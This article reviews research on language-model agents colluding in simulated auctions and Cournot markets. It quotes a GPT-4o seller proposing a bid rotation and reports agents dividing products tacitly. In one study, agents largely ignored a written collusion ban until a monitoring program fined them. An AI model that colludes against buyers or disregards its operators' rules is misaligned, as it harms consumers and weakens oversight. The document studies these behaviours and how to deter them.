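# Bid rigging and market division by language-model agents

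## What bid rigging and market division are, and how a language model comes to bid

Bid rigging is coordination among bidders over who wins an auction or at what price. In market division, competitors leave products, customers or territories to one another. Human firms have long done both, and researchers have recently found similar patterns in simulated markets where the participants are language-model agents. These agents are large language models that a program calls repeatedly with market data and instructions. The program carries out their replies as bids, prices or quantities. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one such market. A seller agent running on the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote to a rival seller: "This round: you set 71, I set 70 → I win." The message added that the other seller would win the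 next round. The agent's prompt included an instruction to maximize profit and an explanation of how to send messages, but no suggestion of what to use them for.

### The schemes and their names

The GPT-4o seller was proposing a bid rotation, in which all the bidders keep bidding but take turns winning. For example, three paving firms might each win every third road contract. The OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its guidelines on public procurement that instead of taking equal turns, a cartel may hand out contract volumes in proportion to each company's size.

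In bid suppression, a bidder stays out or withdraws its bid so that a chosen rival wins. For example, a caterer that bids for a school contract every year doesn't bid this time, and its partner gets the job. Simulated agents often have to submit a number in every round, so the closest they can come to staying out is bidding to lose. A cover bid is also meant to lose, but its purpose is to give the appearance of competition. The chosen winner might quote $1 million and its partner $1.2 million so that the buyer has two offers to compare. According to the US Department of Justice's *Price Fixing, Bid Rigging, and Market Allocation Schemes*, a primer for the public, cover bids are the most frequent form of bid rigging. In a simulation where nobody inspects the bids, a losing bid can't mislead anyone, so "cover bid" is probably the wrong name for it.

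Market division eliminates most of the bidding because firms agree in advance who will supply what. For example, two dairies might agree that one will supply the schools north of a river and the other those to the south. In the version most relevant to the experiments, one firm makes only product A and the other only product B. Cartels also combine these schemes, for instance by using cover bids to disguise a rotation.

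Collusion is explicit when the participants communicate and agree, and tacit when they reach the same result only by observing and responding to each other's moves. Agents without a message channel can collude only tacitly. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a tacit signal, in which a seller in a stalled market lowers its asking price by one cent. The cut wins the seller hardly any business, but the other sellers may read it as a willingness to cooperate.

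What counts as "collusion" is less settled. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the word for cooperation among AI systems in competitive settings, such as markets, where people do not want them to cooperate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, define it more broadly, based only on the outcome, as learning algorithms producing results more profitable than competition would allow when no human designed them to. This definition is easy to apply to a simulation, but it also covers agents that are merely bad at competing.

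Colluding bidders harm the seller by pushing the price down when they are buying, as in a sale of advertising space, and harm the buyer by pushing it up when they are selling, as in a tender for a road. A low bid can therefore be a sign of collusion when the bidders are buying and of healthy competition when they are selling.

Bid suppression differs from depressed bidding, which means bids systematically less competitive than the competitive benchmark, whatever the cause. In bid suppression, a bidder stands aside for a chosen winner. Depressed bidding may have no chosen winner; for example, two buyers may both bid far too little, round after round, with chance deciding between them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) saw bids fall in this way in first-price auctions between programs using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error algorithm that keeps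 a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. They found the result "reminiscent of tacit collusion". *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports the same finding but calls it "bid suppression", while Agrawal and colleagues reserve that term for a bidder who makes way for a partner. Readers who know the term from antitrust guides will therefore find it used in two senses in the algorithm papers, and low bids alone do not show which behavior is present.

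### Auction formats

The rules of an auction decide what a cheat can gain and what the others can see.

- In a first-price auction the bidders hand in sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidding one's full value leaves no profit, so each bidder wants to offer only as much as it takes to beat the rest.
- In a second-price auction the bidders again hand in sealed bids and the highest wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. One's own bid then settles whether one wins and not what one pays, which makes bidding one's true value the safe course.
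- In an ascending auction, the familiar saleroom kind, the price climbs in the open until one bidder remains. The winner pays roughly the price at which the last rival gave up, much as in a second-price auction, except that the bidding takes place in public.
- In a Dutch auction the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. Whoever stops the fall pays the price showing at that moment, so each bidder faces the same problem as in a first-price auction: it must settle on a number without knowing its rivals' numbers.
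- In a double auction buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when the two cross. Agrawal and colleagues match the highest bids with the lowest asks and set the price halfway between, so that a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 trade at $93.
- In lowest-bid procurement a buyer invites offers, and the lowest offer wins and receives the price it asked. This is a first-price auction turned upside down, and a cartel in it raises the price.

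Market division also occurs without an auction. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) sets the price of each product at α − Q/β, where Q is the combined output of all firms and α and β are fixed numbers that describe demand.

Lin and colleagues use two measures, one for whether firms have split such a market and one for whether consumers are harmed. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares. With two firms, it is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a monopoly. The consumer surplus ratio (CSR) is consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, divided by its value under competition. A CSR below 1 means that consumers lose. An HHI of 1 in each product shows that the firms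 have specialised, but not that consumers lose, because firms may have innocent reasons to specialise.

### Why repetition matters

A secret deal is hard to keep in a single auction. Suppose two buyers in a first-price auction each value an item at $100, both know this, and a coin toss settles ties. If both bid $40, each has an even chance of a $60 profit, worth $30 on average. But either could bid $41 instead and make $59 for certain. Each has the same reason to outbid the other at every price until the bids are close to $100 and almost no profit is left. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium of the game played once, the one-shot version, is the competitive benchmark throughout this literature. For their auction experiment, Fish and colleagues use the equilibrium in which two bidders with the same value both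 bid that full value.

Repetition changes the incentive to cheat because a bidder that cheats can now lose future profits. The textbook way to use this is a trigger strategy, in which bidders cooperate until someone deviates, then compete permanently. A bidder earns C per round while the deal holds, D in the round in which it cheats, and N per round in the one-shot equilibrium. Cheating therefore gains it D − C once and loses it C − N in every later round.

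How heavily those later losses weigh depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a participant gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. A loss one round away counts δ times its size, a loss two rounds away δ² times, and so on without end. The sum δ + δ² + δ³ + … equals δ/(1 − δ), so the deal can hold if

D − C ≤ (C − N) × δ/(1 − δ).

The one-time gain from cheating must be no larger than the discounted loss afterwards. In the example, a bidder that cheats gains $29 once and then loses $30 a round, so cheating is worthwhile only if it values the next round at less than about half of this one. Rotation makes the condition harder to meet. The bidder whose turn it is to lose earns nothing in that round, so it would gain almost the whole prize by cheating, and it will keep to the agreement only if it believes its own turn will come.

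Repetition helps human cartels in the same way. The OECD observes that frequent, similar tenders make it easier to share out contracts and let members punish one that cheats by competing for the contracts meant for it.

The argument needs a game without a known end. In a known last round, nobody can be punished later for cheating, so everyone cheats. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start, which economists call backward induction. Lin and colleagues therefore did not tell their agents how many rounds there would be, though they note that human subjects often cooperate even when they know when the game will end. Also, meeting the condition shows only that collusion can last. The folk theorem, the general result behind the condition, implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average profit in equilibrium, competitive or collusive,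 but it gives no reason to expect a particular player to reach the collusive one.

A language model's δ is also unclear. Nobody sets it, and Lin and colleagues suspect that it varies with the prompt as well as the model. In spring 2025, Fish and colleagues tried to lower it in a pricing market with two sellers by telling their GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. A calculating player should have become more competitive. The agents' average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction and 1.47 in the one-shot equilibrium. The test had only 12 runs on an old model, but it is a reason to treat the inequality as a benchmark rather than a description of how these agents decide.

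### How a language-model agent plays

A language model by itself only turns text into text. To make it an agent, somebody has to write a program around it, often called a harness, that translates the model's output into actions and the results of those actions into new input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a loop of planning, acting and observing.

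Most of the market experiments use some version of the loop that Fish and colleagues built for pricing. At the start of each round, the program assembles a prompt for each agent. The prompt first states the goal, which is to maximise the user's profit in the long run, and the unit cost of the product. It then includes two short files, one of plans and one of insights, that the model wrote in the previous round, and a table of up to the last 100 rounds showing the agent's own prices, sales and profits and its competitor's prices. The prompt ends with a form where the model enters its observations, new text for each of the two files, and its chosen price, "just the number, nothing else".

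The program extracts the price from the model's reply. If the reply is not in the required format, the program prompts the model again, up to ten times. It then uses all the prices to calculate what each firm sold and earned, adds a line to the table, overwrites the two files and begins the next round. In the auction version, the agent's valuation of the item replaces the cost, and bids replace prices.

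The model retains nothing from one round to the next, because each call is a separate computation. The same model may be answering for both competitors, but neither agent can read the other's notes. An agent's only memory is the market history and its two files of notes. To keep retaliating against a competitor for five rounds, or to keep track of whose turn it is, the agent has to find the relevant information there.

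In 2024, Fish and colleagues tested how much the notes contribute, using GPT-4 as a single seller and running each variant 12 times. The agent settled on the most profitable price in all 12 runs with both files, 12 without the insights, 11 without the plans, and only 6 when the program wiped both files after every round. Because there was no competitor, the test shows that notes help an agent find a good price, but not that they help two agents collude.

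Other teams varied this set-up. Lin and colleagues kept the two files but cut the history to 15 rounds. Agrawal and colleagues let their agents add one entry per round to a permanent memory store and revise a "strategy scratchpad". In their basic set-up, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers. Messaging makes a different kind of collusion possible, because an agent can propose a deal instead of hinting at one.

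A language-model agent of this kind needs no training in the market where it plays, whereas a Q-learning program must first go through a long and costly period of trial and error. The agent is also less predictable, because the model draws its words partly at random. Two runs with identical instructions can end differently, so a single striking transcript is weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs.

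Models have changed a great deal since most of these experiments. Fish and colleagues reran their two-seller pricing market in February 2026 on GPT-5.2, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79, compared with 1.47 in the one-shot equilibrium and 1.92 if a monopolist owned both firms.

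## Two firms and two products: the market-division experiment of Lin and colleagues

In the pricing market of Fish and colleagues, two sellers could collude only by charging more. In the market Lin and colleagues built, two firms can also collude by dividing the products between them. Each firm can make two products, A and B, and the firms may compete in both or take one each. The agents often split the products this way although they could not communicate, which Lin and colleagues call collusion. However, the costs they chose make such a split easy to reach, so judging how much the result proves takes some arithmetic.

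### The market and the agents

The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the number of units of that product the two firms together put on the market. In the main setting, firm 1 makes a unit of A for $40 and a unit of B for $50, while firm 2 makes a unit of A for $50 and a unit of B for $40. Below, a firm's "cheap" product is the one it makes for $40, and its "dear" product is the one it makes for $50.

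In each round, each agent chooses how many units of each product to make without seeing the other's choice. A run lasts 50 rounds, but the agents don't know this number. Besides its two files of notes, each agent sees the quantities, prices, market shares and profits from up to 15 past rounds, except its rival's profits. The prompt published with the first version of the paper also leaves out the price formula, so an agent knows only that the price depends on the total quantity sold and has to work out the rest by trial and error.

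Lin and colleagues tested six models in this market: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The newest date from spring 2025. Both firms in a run always used the same model, so that a difference in ability couldn't distort the result. The researchers chose two products partly because economists have written little about this variant of Cournot competition, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answer.

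The paper has changed a good deal since its 2024 version, which Lin and colleagues presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. That version used only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and capped each firm's total output at 100 units. It measured specialisation by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their average. A firm scores 0 if it makes equal amounts of A and B, and 1 if it makes only one of them.

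The 2025 revision added the six newer models and measured concentration by the HHI. Economists usually call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 0.25, but with two firms the HHI can't fall below 0.5, so only its distance from the competitive value is informative here. The revision also added the CSR so that it could show harm to consumers as well as specialisation.

### What competition and division would pay

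The one-shot Nash equilibrium can be worked out one product at a time. For product A, firm 1's profit is its margin multiplied by its output:

(100 − (q₁ + q₂)/2 − 40) × q₁

For any given output of firm 2, this is highest when q₁ = 60 − q₂/2. Firm 2 pays $50 a unit, so its best output is q₂ = 50 − q₁/2. Both conditions hold only when firm 1 makes 46.7 units and firm 2 makes 26.7. The price is then $63.33, and firm 1 earns $1,089 from A while firm 2 earns $356. The roles are reversed for product B, so each firm earns $1,444 a round in total. The market shares are 64% and 36%, which gives an HHI of 0.54.

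If each firm makes only its cheap product, it is alone in that market and does best by selling 60 units at $70 each, for a profit of $1,800. No other arrangement would give the two firms a higher combined profit. The HHI rises to 1. Consumer surplus in each product is Q²/4, so the CSR is (60/73.3)², or 0.67, which means buyers lose a third of what they would have gained under competition.

Either firm could cheat by going back into its dear product. With the rival's 60 units already on the market, the best it can do is to add 20. That pushes the price down to $60 and earns the cheat $200, on top of the $1,800 from its own product. If the rival answers by competing for good, the cheat's profit falls from $1,800 to $1,444 in every later round, a loss of $356 each time. Under the trigger-strategy condition from the previous section, the deal can hold if

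200 ≤ 356 × δ/(1 − δ),

which means a discount factor of at least 0.36. A firm that values next round's profit at only half of this round's would still find it worth keeping to its own product.

If both firms instead have a unit cost of $50 for both products, each earns $1,111 a round under competition and $1,250 under division, so they have less to lose if division breaks down. Cheating is also more profitable, because the intruder no longer has a cost disadvantage. It makes 25 units of the rival's product and earns an extra $312.50. Sustaining division therefore requires a higher discount factor, at least 0.69.

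Firms with equal costs also have an easier way to collude. Each can stay in both markets and make 25 units of each product instead of the competitive 33.3. Prices and profits are the same as under market division. A firm that cheated would raise its output to 37.5 units of each product and gain only $156.25, so the arrangement holds at discount factors of 0.53 or higher.

| | Costs of 40 and 50 | Costs of 49 and 50 | Both costs 50 |
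|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive output per firm (cheap, dear) | 46.7 and 26.7 | 34.7 and 32.7 | 33.3 and 33.3 |
| Competitive profit per firm | $1,444 | $1,134 | $1,111 |
| Profit per firm under division | $1,800 | $1,301 | $1,250 |
| CSR under division | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| One-round gain from re-entry | $200 | $300 | $313 |
| Discount factor that division needs | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The main experiment uses the setting in which division is easiest to sustain, because it requires very little self-restraint. Each firm makes 60 units of its lower-cost product, as a completely short-sighted firm would if it had no rival in that market. It only has to refrain from making 20 units of its higher-cost product, which would raise its profit that round by about 11%. The cost difference also determines which firm should take which product, which would otherwise be awkward to settle without communicating.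 Division between firms with equal costs would be much more surprising.

### Spheres of influence

Economists have long suspected that firms compete less hard when they meet in several markets. Edwards remarked in 1955 that repeated contact between large conglomerates "may blunt the edge of their competition" (quoted in Sørgard's lecture slides). Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, later developed a formal theory of when such contact helps firms sustain cooperation. In their model, a firm that cheats in one market faces punishment in all of them, as Fernández and Marín explain in a study of Spanish hotels.

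This doesn't automatically help a cartel, because a firm that expects to be punished in every market may as well cheat in all of them. This leads to the "irrelevance result" set out by Sørgard, that identical firms in identical markets gain nothing from meeting in a second market. The equal-cost case above is an example. If the firms share one product at restricted output, a firm that cheats gains $78 and then loses $69 a round. With two products, it gains $156 and then loses $139 a round. The gain and the loss both double, so the required discount factor stays at 0.53.

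Cost differences change this. Suppose that only product A existed, with one firm paying $40 a unit and the other $50. The high-cost firm would earn $356 a round by competing and nothing by staying out, so it would not leave, however patient it was. With product B added, the same firm can give up the $356 in A and see its profit in B rise from $1,089 to $1,800 in return. Each firm leaves the market in which the other is stronger, and both earn more. Writers on multimarket contact call the markets that firms keep in this way "spheres of influence".

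The split that Lin and colleagues observed is therefore what a 1990 theory predicts for patient firms with these costs. This match with a known collusive equilibrium makes the result more credible as collusion, and it means the agents didn't have to find an unusual strategy.

Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, extended the theory to firms that collude only by staying out of each other's markets. Such a cartel is easy to monitor because members only have to watch which firms enter which markets, and can ignore prices and quantities. In Byford and Gans's model, mutual avoidance has an advantage over sharing markets when direct competition would leave firms with very little profit. Competition in the market of Lin and colleagues is mild by that standard. With equal costs, two competing firms keep 89% of the profit they would make under division, so the threat of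 a return to competition is a fairly weak deterrent.

The incentive to cheat also depends on timing. The agents choose simultaneously, so an entrant faces the incumbent's full output of 60 units and earns $200 in its first round. Byford and Gans instead assume that a firm sees an entrant arrive before it sets its own output. Under that assumption, the incumbent would cut its output to 46.7 units and the entrant would earn $356 in its first round. Cheating would then be more attractive, and division would need a discount factor of 0.5.

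### What the agents did

Lin and colleagues present one run in detail, between two GPT-4.1 agents that each had a unit cost of $40 for one product and $50 for the other. Each firm ended up as the only seller of the product it could make for less, with an HHI of 1.0 in both markets. The CSR was about 0.73, a little above the 0.67 of a perfect cartel. That corresponds to roughly 62.5 units of each product at a price just under $69. At those quantities each firm would earn $1,797 a round, $3 less than the maximum.

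The other models were less effective as cartels. Lin and colleagues report that many of the six could divide the market, but only a few also restricted production at consumers' expense. Specialisation alone need not hurt buyers. If each firm dropped the product that cost it more to make and made 73.3 units of its cheaper one, the HHI would be 1, yet buyers would still get the competitive quantity at the competitive price. Each firm would earn $1,711, well above the competitive $1,444, because neither would be making anything at the higher cost.

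Some cases in the first version of the paper seem to have been even better for consumers. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which later re-ran the experiment, summarises that version's results. With unequal costs, the firms split the products in all 10 reported runs, but they often overproduced, settling at around 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do that, 85 units of each product reach the market and the price drops to $57.50. Consumer surplus is then about a third higher than under competition, and each firm earns $1,437.50, slightly less than it would by competing. The coefficient of variation is 0.88, which looks like near-complete market division, even though the firms gain nothing from it.

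Lin and colleagues then varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They ran GPT-4.1 at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 under two cost settings, with five runs for each combination, 30 in all. They report statistically significant departures from the competitive benchmark. The pattern therefore probably doesn't depend on one particular temperature, although five runs per combination are too few to tell whether temperature makes it somewhat more or less common.

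The most impressive single result comes from the one reported run with costs of 49 and 50. Specialising saves only a dollar a unit, and under competition each firm would make almost equal amounts of the two products. The GPT-4.1 agents still reached what Lin and colleagues describe as a collusive outcome. Division in this setting requires a discount factor of 0.64, so efficiency can't account for much of it. But each agent could still use the one-dollar gap to choose which product to favour, and a model might follow a crude rule such as "make the cheaper one" without considering its rival.

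That cue disappears when costs are exactly equal. In a representative run from the first version of the paper, with all costs at $50, total output moved towards the monopoly level while neither firm specialised very much. The firms came closer to sharing both markets at restricted output, which takes less patience to sustain, than to dividing them. When all costs were $40, the firms' allocations stayed fairly similar throughout. The revision again includes equal costs of $50, with all six models and in half of the temperature runs.

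The significance tests call for some caution, especially for equal costs. Lin and colleagues resample the 50 rounds of a run in blocks of seven and test whether the average HHI is above its Nash value. This shows that fluctuation from round to round doesn't explain a run's average, but not how often new runs would turn out the same way. Evidence for that depends on the number of runs. With equal costs, the Nash value is 0.5, which is also the lowest HHI that two firms can produce, so any unevenness pushes the average above it. Two agents at 30 and 40 units that swap places at random have an HHI of 0.51 and would pass the test.

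The first version also included a price-setting market in which neither firm began with an advantage. Each started with $8,500 in cash and a cost of $100 for each product, and could pay $10,000 to cut a product's cost to $80 and another $10,000 to cut it to $50. The GPT-4o agents specialised in different products in only two of 10 runs. In seven runs one firm pulled ahead and took over both products, and in one run both firms charged the same price, above the equilibrium. The comparison is imperfect because this game rewards whoever invests first, but the result is some evidence that these agents don't always divide the market when there are two products.

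### The 2026 re-run

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the quantity-setting market in January 2026 with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept the original cap of 100 units but gave the agents 30 rounds of history. Three of the six pairings matched a model with itself, and the other three paired different models. They ran each pairing 15 times under the basic rules, for a total of 90 runs, far more than in the original experiment.

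They sorted the runs by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the Nash values. Half of the runs counted as "severe", 21% as strong, 18% as moderate and 11% as mild. The average HHI was 49% above its Nash value, or about 0.80 with costs of 40 and 50. Pairs of different models scored about as high as pairs of the same model, so division doesn't depend on both firms running the same model. The original design had left that possibility open.

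The label "severe" overstates what the classification shows. A run can be classified as severe collusion if just one of the two firms puts more than about 84% of its output into a single product. The classification also uses only market structure and leaves out consumer surplus, so it could include runs with harmless specialisation, or even with the overproduction described above. The re-run is good evidence that newer models specialise in this market, but much weaker evidence on whether that specialisation harms buyers.

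### Whether it is collusion

Lin and colleagues' main evidence of collusion is their report that an agent never returned to a product it had left, although returning would have raised its profit at once. They take this as a sign that the agents understood that re-entry would provoke retaliation, and they compare the behaviour to tacit collusion in equilibrium. Their definition of collusion includes tacit agreements to divide a market, so it can apply even though the agents had no way to message each other. They don't claim that every deployment would end this way, but they consider one realistic scenario in which harmless-looking prompts lead to collusion enough to worry a regulator.

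One detail of the first version's prompt supports them. The agents read that they could achieve high long-run profit "by maximizing per-round profits", and an agent that followed this advice exactly would have gone back into its higher-cost product for the extra $200. There is also some evidence that models can find the competitive quantities when the situation calls for it. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), language models, GPT-4 in particular, consistently made the best choice against rivals that always played the Nash quantity or always responded optimally to the last round. If that ability carries over to two products, incompetence is a less likely reason for an agent to leave one of them.

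Other parts of the prompt point the agents towards specialisation. The revised version includes a remark that producing none of a product may be justified. The first version describes the job as allocating production resources between two products, which implies that making more of one means making less of the other. But the two markets have separate demand, and a competitive firm makes only 73.3 units in total, so even the cap of 100 wouldn't force a choice.

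Such hints may matter a lot. In the price-setting market, Lin and colleagues had to tell the agents in capital letters that they didn't need to sell both products, because the agents often assumed that they did. So without a hint, the agents there tended to stay in both markets. Only runs with different wording can show how much the quantity-setting result depends on the hint.

The cost difference can also lead the agents to divide the market without either of them considering cooperation. Agents that don't know the demand curve have to experiment, and some of their experiments will put too many units on sale. Suppose 110 units of A are on sale in an early round, so the price is $45. The firm with the lower cost still makes $5 a unit, while the other loses $5 a unit. The second firm notes in its insights file that A is unprofitable and drops it. The same thing happens in product B with the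 firms' roles reversed, and within a few rounds the market is divided.

This account explains how an agent might leave a product better than it explains why the agent stays away. Once its rival settles at about 60 units, the agent can see in the market data that the price is near $70 for a product it can make for $50. A firm told to explore should try making a few units. Patience, in the sense of the trigger strategy, would explain why it doesn't, and so would inertia. The history covers only 15 rounds, so an agent that left 15 rounds ago has no record of making the product except what it wrote in its insights file, which may be a judgment from the period of overproduction. The prompt also allows agents to settle on a strategy once they are confident in it.

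The agents' own notes are not enough to settle the question. One GPT-4.1 agent read a line in the prompt about 100 units as a limit on its output. An agent with that belief has an ordinary business reason, unrelated to retaliation, to concentrate on the product with the wider margin. A Claude agent considered re-entry in one of its notes, and Lin and colleagues take this to mean that it saw the temptation and resisted it. But a firm that is still considering a return hasn't obviously accepted a division of territory, and it might have re-entered in the next few rounds. In any case, a model writes its notes in the same reply as its quantities, and the notes may not accurately describe how it chose those quantities.

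Courts face a similar difficulty with human firms. Byford and Gans describe two newspaper publishers on the Murray River in South Australia. When one began selling its paper in the town of Mannum, the other, Rural Press, wrote that it might have to expand into new areas itself. The first publisher promptly withdrew, and on this evidence the Australian courts fined both. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), by contrast, regional telephone companies had never entered each other's territories, and the US Supreme Court declined to treat that alone as a conspiracy.

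The agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment look more like the telephone companies. No agent returned to a product it had left, so we don't know whether its rival would have retaliated, and the threat of retaliation that is supposed to sustain the arrangement is only inferred. Unlike a court, an experimenter can test for it by making one agent re-enter and observing how the other responds.

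## Prompt wording and rules in the two-product market

Hints in Lin and colleagues' prompt may have caused some of the market division they saw. Two later experiments kept the two firms and two products but changed what the agents read, and one also changed what the firms earned.

### An efficiency prompt and a dominance prompt

Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, ran the market on Google's Gemini with two prompts, for ten rounds each. The first set the goal of maximising profit "by outperforming your competitor, Firm B" and recommended "aggressive tactics and competitive strategies". The second set the goal of profit "through efficient decision-making" and recommended "strategic planning and operational efficiency". Under the second prompt, each firm had one product to itself after two rounds, whereas under the first the firms took five rounds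 to specialise even partially.

Jain and Kiran offer three explanations. Dividing the market is an obvious solution for an agent trying to be efficient, whereas an agent trying to dominate has many tactics to weigh. Business texts in the training data often present specialisation as efficient. Finally, they think efficiency language makes communication between the agents clearer.

The last explanation is hard to reconcile with a market in which the agents send no messages. The first is only half right, because dividing the market is best for the two firms together but not for either one alone. In Lin and colleagues' market, a firm could earn an extra $200 in a round by returning to the product it had left. The point about training data is plausible, but Jain and Kiran didn't test it.

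A simpler possible explanation is that the agents were pursuing different goals. The dominance prompt included an instruction to "capture market share", and a firm that drops a product gives up its whole share of that market.

The experiment is also very small. Jain and Kiran don't give the number of runs, the version of Gemini or the firms' costs. A gap of three rounds could therefore be due to chance, and the agents asked for "efficient production" may have made whichever product cost them less.

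They also write that there was "no memory exchange", which leaves it unclear whether the agents had any record of their own plans from one round to the next. Either way, two rounds are too few for either firm to learn how its rival responds to an intrusion, and ten are too few to see whether a market split lasts. The result justifies testing prompts more carefully, but it is weak evidence that efficiency language causes collusion.

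Evidence from pricing markets is stronger. Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both asked for long-run profit. One also warned against undermining profitability, and the other added that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. Their GPT-4 agents charged more when given the profitability warning. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the comparison on DeepSeek-V3.1 with 21 runs per prompt. Average prices ended above the one-shot equilibrium in 76% of runs with the profitability warning and 29% of runs with the undercutting reminder. The difference in average price was statistically significant (p = 0.00006).

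Prompt framing also seems to matter when firms choose quantities. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents in Cournot competition tended to cooperate when their goals covered many rounds and the prompt presented the game as one where both sides could gain. The agents often appealed to fairness in their written reasoning.

### A written ban and a schedule of fines

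In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes, including the ungoverned market described in the previous section. They ran the same six pairings of models 15 times under each regime.

In the second regime, called "Constitutional", the prompt contained a notice prohibiting collusion, output restriction and "Specialising on specific products while ceding others to competitors". The notice warned that someone might be monitoring the agents' decisions, but violations had no consequences.

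In the third, "Institutional" regime, a separate program checked the market for concentration, specialisation and suspiciously coordinated output. It first issued a warning. If the problem continued, it fined the firm 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. It could also suspend a firm, which forced the firm's output to zero for a few rounds. A firm could recover its standing by making its production less concentrated for consecutive rounds. In every round, each agent read a notice giving its own firm's status and its rival's.

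The main measure is the same rating as before, given as a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). In the table, values after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 ± 1.06 | 3.02 ± 1.05 | 1.82 ± 0.93 |
| HHI above Nash value | 49% ± 35 | 42% ± 30 | 18% ± 22 |
| Coefficient of variation above Nash value (more specialised firm) | 137% ± 92 | 125% ± 80 | 27% ± 47 |
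| Runs rated strong or severe | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs rated severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Combined profit over the run | $79,829 ± 11,317 | $76,711 ± 11,161 | $66,815 ± 13,706 |

The coefficients of variation mean that, on average, the more specialised firm put about 82% of its output into one product when there were no rules, 81% under the ban and 67% under fines. The share in the Nash equilibrium is 64%.

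The ban lowered the average tier by 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, so it may have helped slightly or not at all. Fines lowered the tier by 1.28, with an interval from about 1.0 to 1.6. These intervals, calculated from the standard deviations, treat all 90 runs as independent, although runs of the same pairing share the same models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore also ran a stricter test that counts each pairing as one observation. Fines lowered the average tier in all six pairings, which gives p = 0.03, the lowest value this test can produce with six pairings.

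The ban may have affected models differently, which the overall average would not show. The average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. With 15 runs per cell, either change could be noise.

The ungoverned runs only partly reproduce the original finding. In their first version, Lin and colleagues reported a near-complete split in all 10 runs with unequal costs, whereas only half of the runs here were severe. The weaker result could be due to the different models or to the new prompt, which left out the remark that producing none of a product may be justified. But 71% of runs were still strong or severe, so the agents don't need that remark to specialise.

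It is less clear that they profited from it. Two competing firms would earn $2,889 a round between them, so the ungoverned pairs' average total of $79,829 equals 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. One published notice comes from round 25, so the runs lasted at least that long. If the runs ended there, the firms earned about 11% more than competing firms would have. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms earned less than competitors would have, and the shortfall would be 45% at 50 rounds, the length of the original experiment. In that case, much of the "severe collusion" could have been the unprofitable overproduction seen in the first version of the original experiment.

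### Why a fine may work where a ban fails

A ban and a fine both reach a language model as text in its prompt, and the model has no money to lose, but the two affect its goal of maximising long-run profit differently. The ban, which the agents ignored, adds a second instruction that conflicts with that goal, so the model has to decide how much weight to give each. A fine lowers the profit itself, which gives even an agent that cares only about its original goal a reason to comply.

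Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express this as a condition. Enforcement deters collusion if

p × S ≥ π_C − π_N,

where p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and π_C and π_N are profits per round under collusion and competition. In this market, the right-hand side is $356. At the lowest rate, a fine on the $1,800 that a firm earns under perfect division is $630. If we treat each round separately, division stops paying once the firm expects a fine in more than about 57% of rounds. At the highest rate, 20% is enough.

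Announcing penalties wasn't enough to make most agents follow the rules. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 runs. In those 81 runs, the first sanction took effect around round five on average.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. The notices in the Institutional regime also advised firms to "Diversify across commodities" and gave the number of clean rounds they still needed. These instructions were more specific than the ban, and the agents received them every round with updated feedback. A fourth regime with the same notices but no deductions would show how much the fines contributed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also chose their penalty schedule by testing several candidates before the main runs, whereas the ban was a single fixed text, so the result compares a tuned system of enforcement with one particular prohibition.

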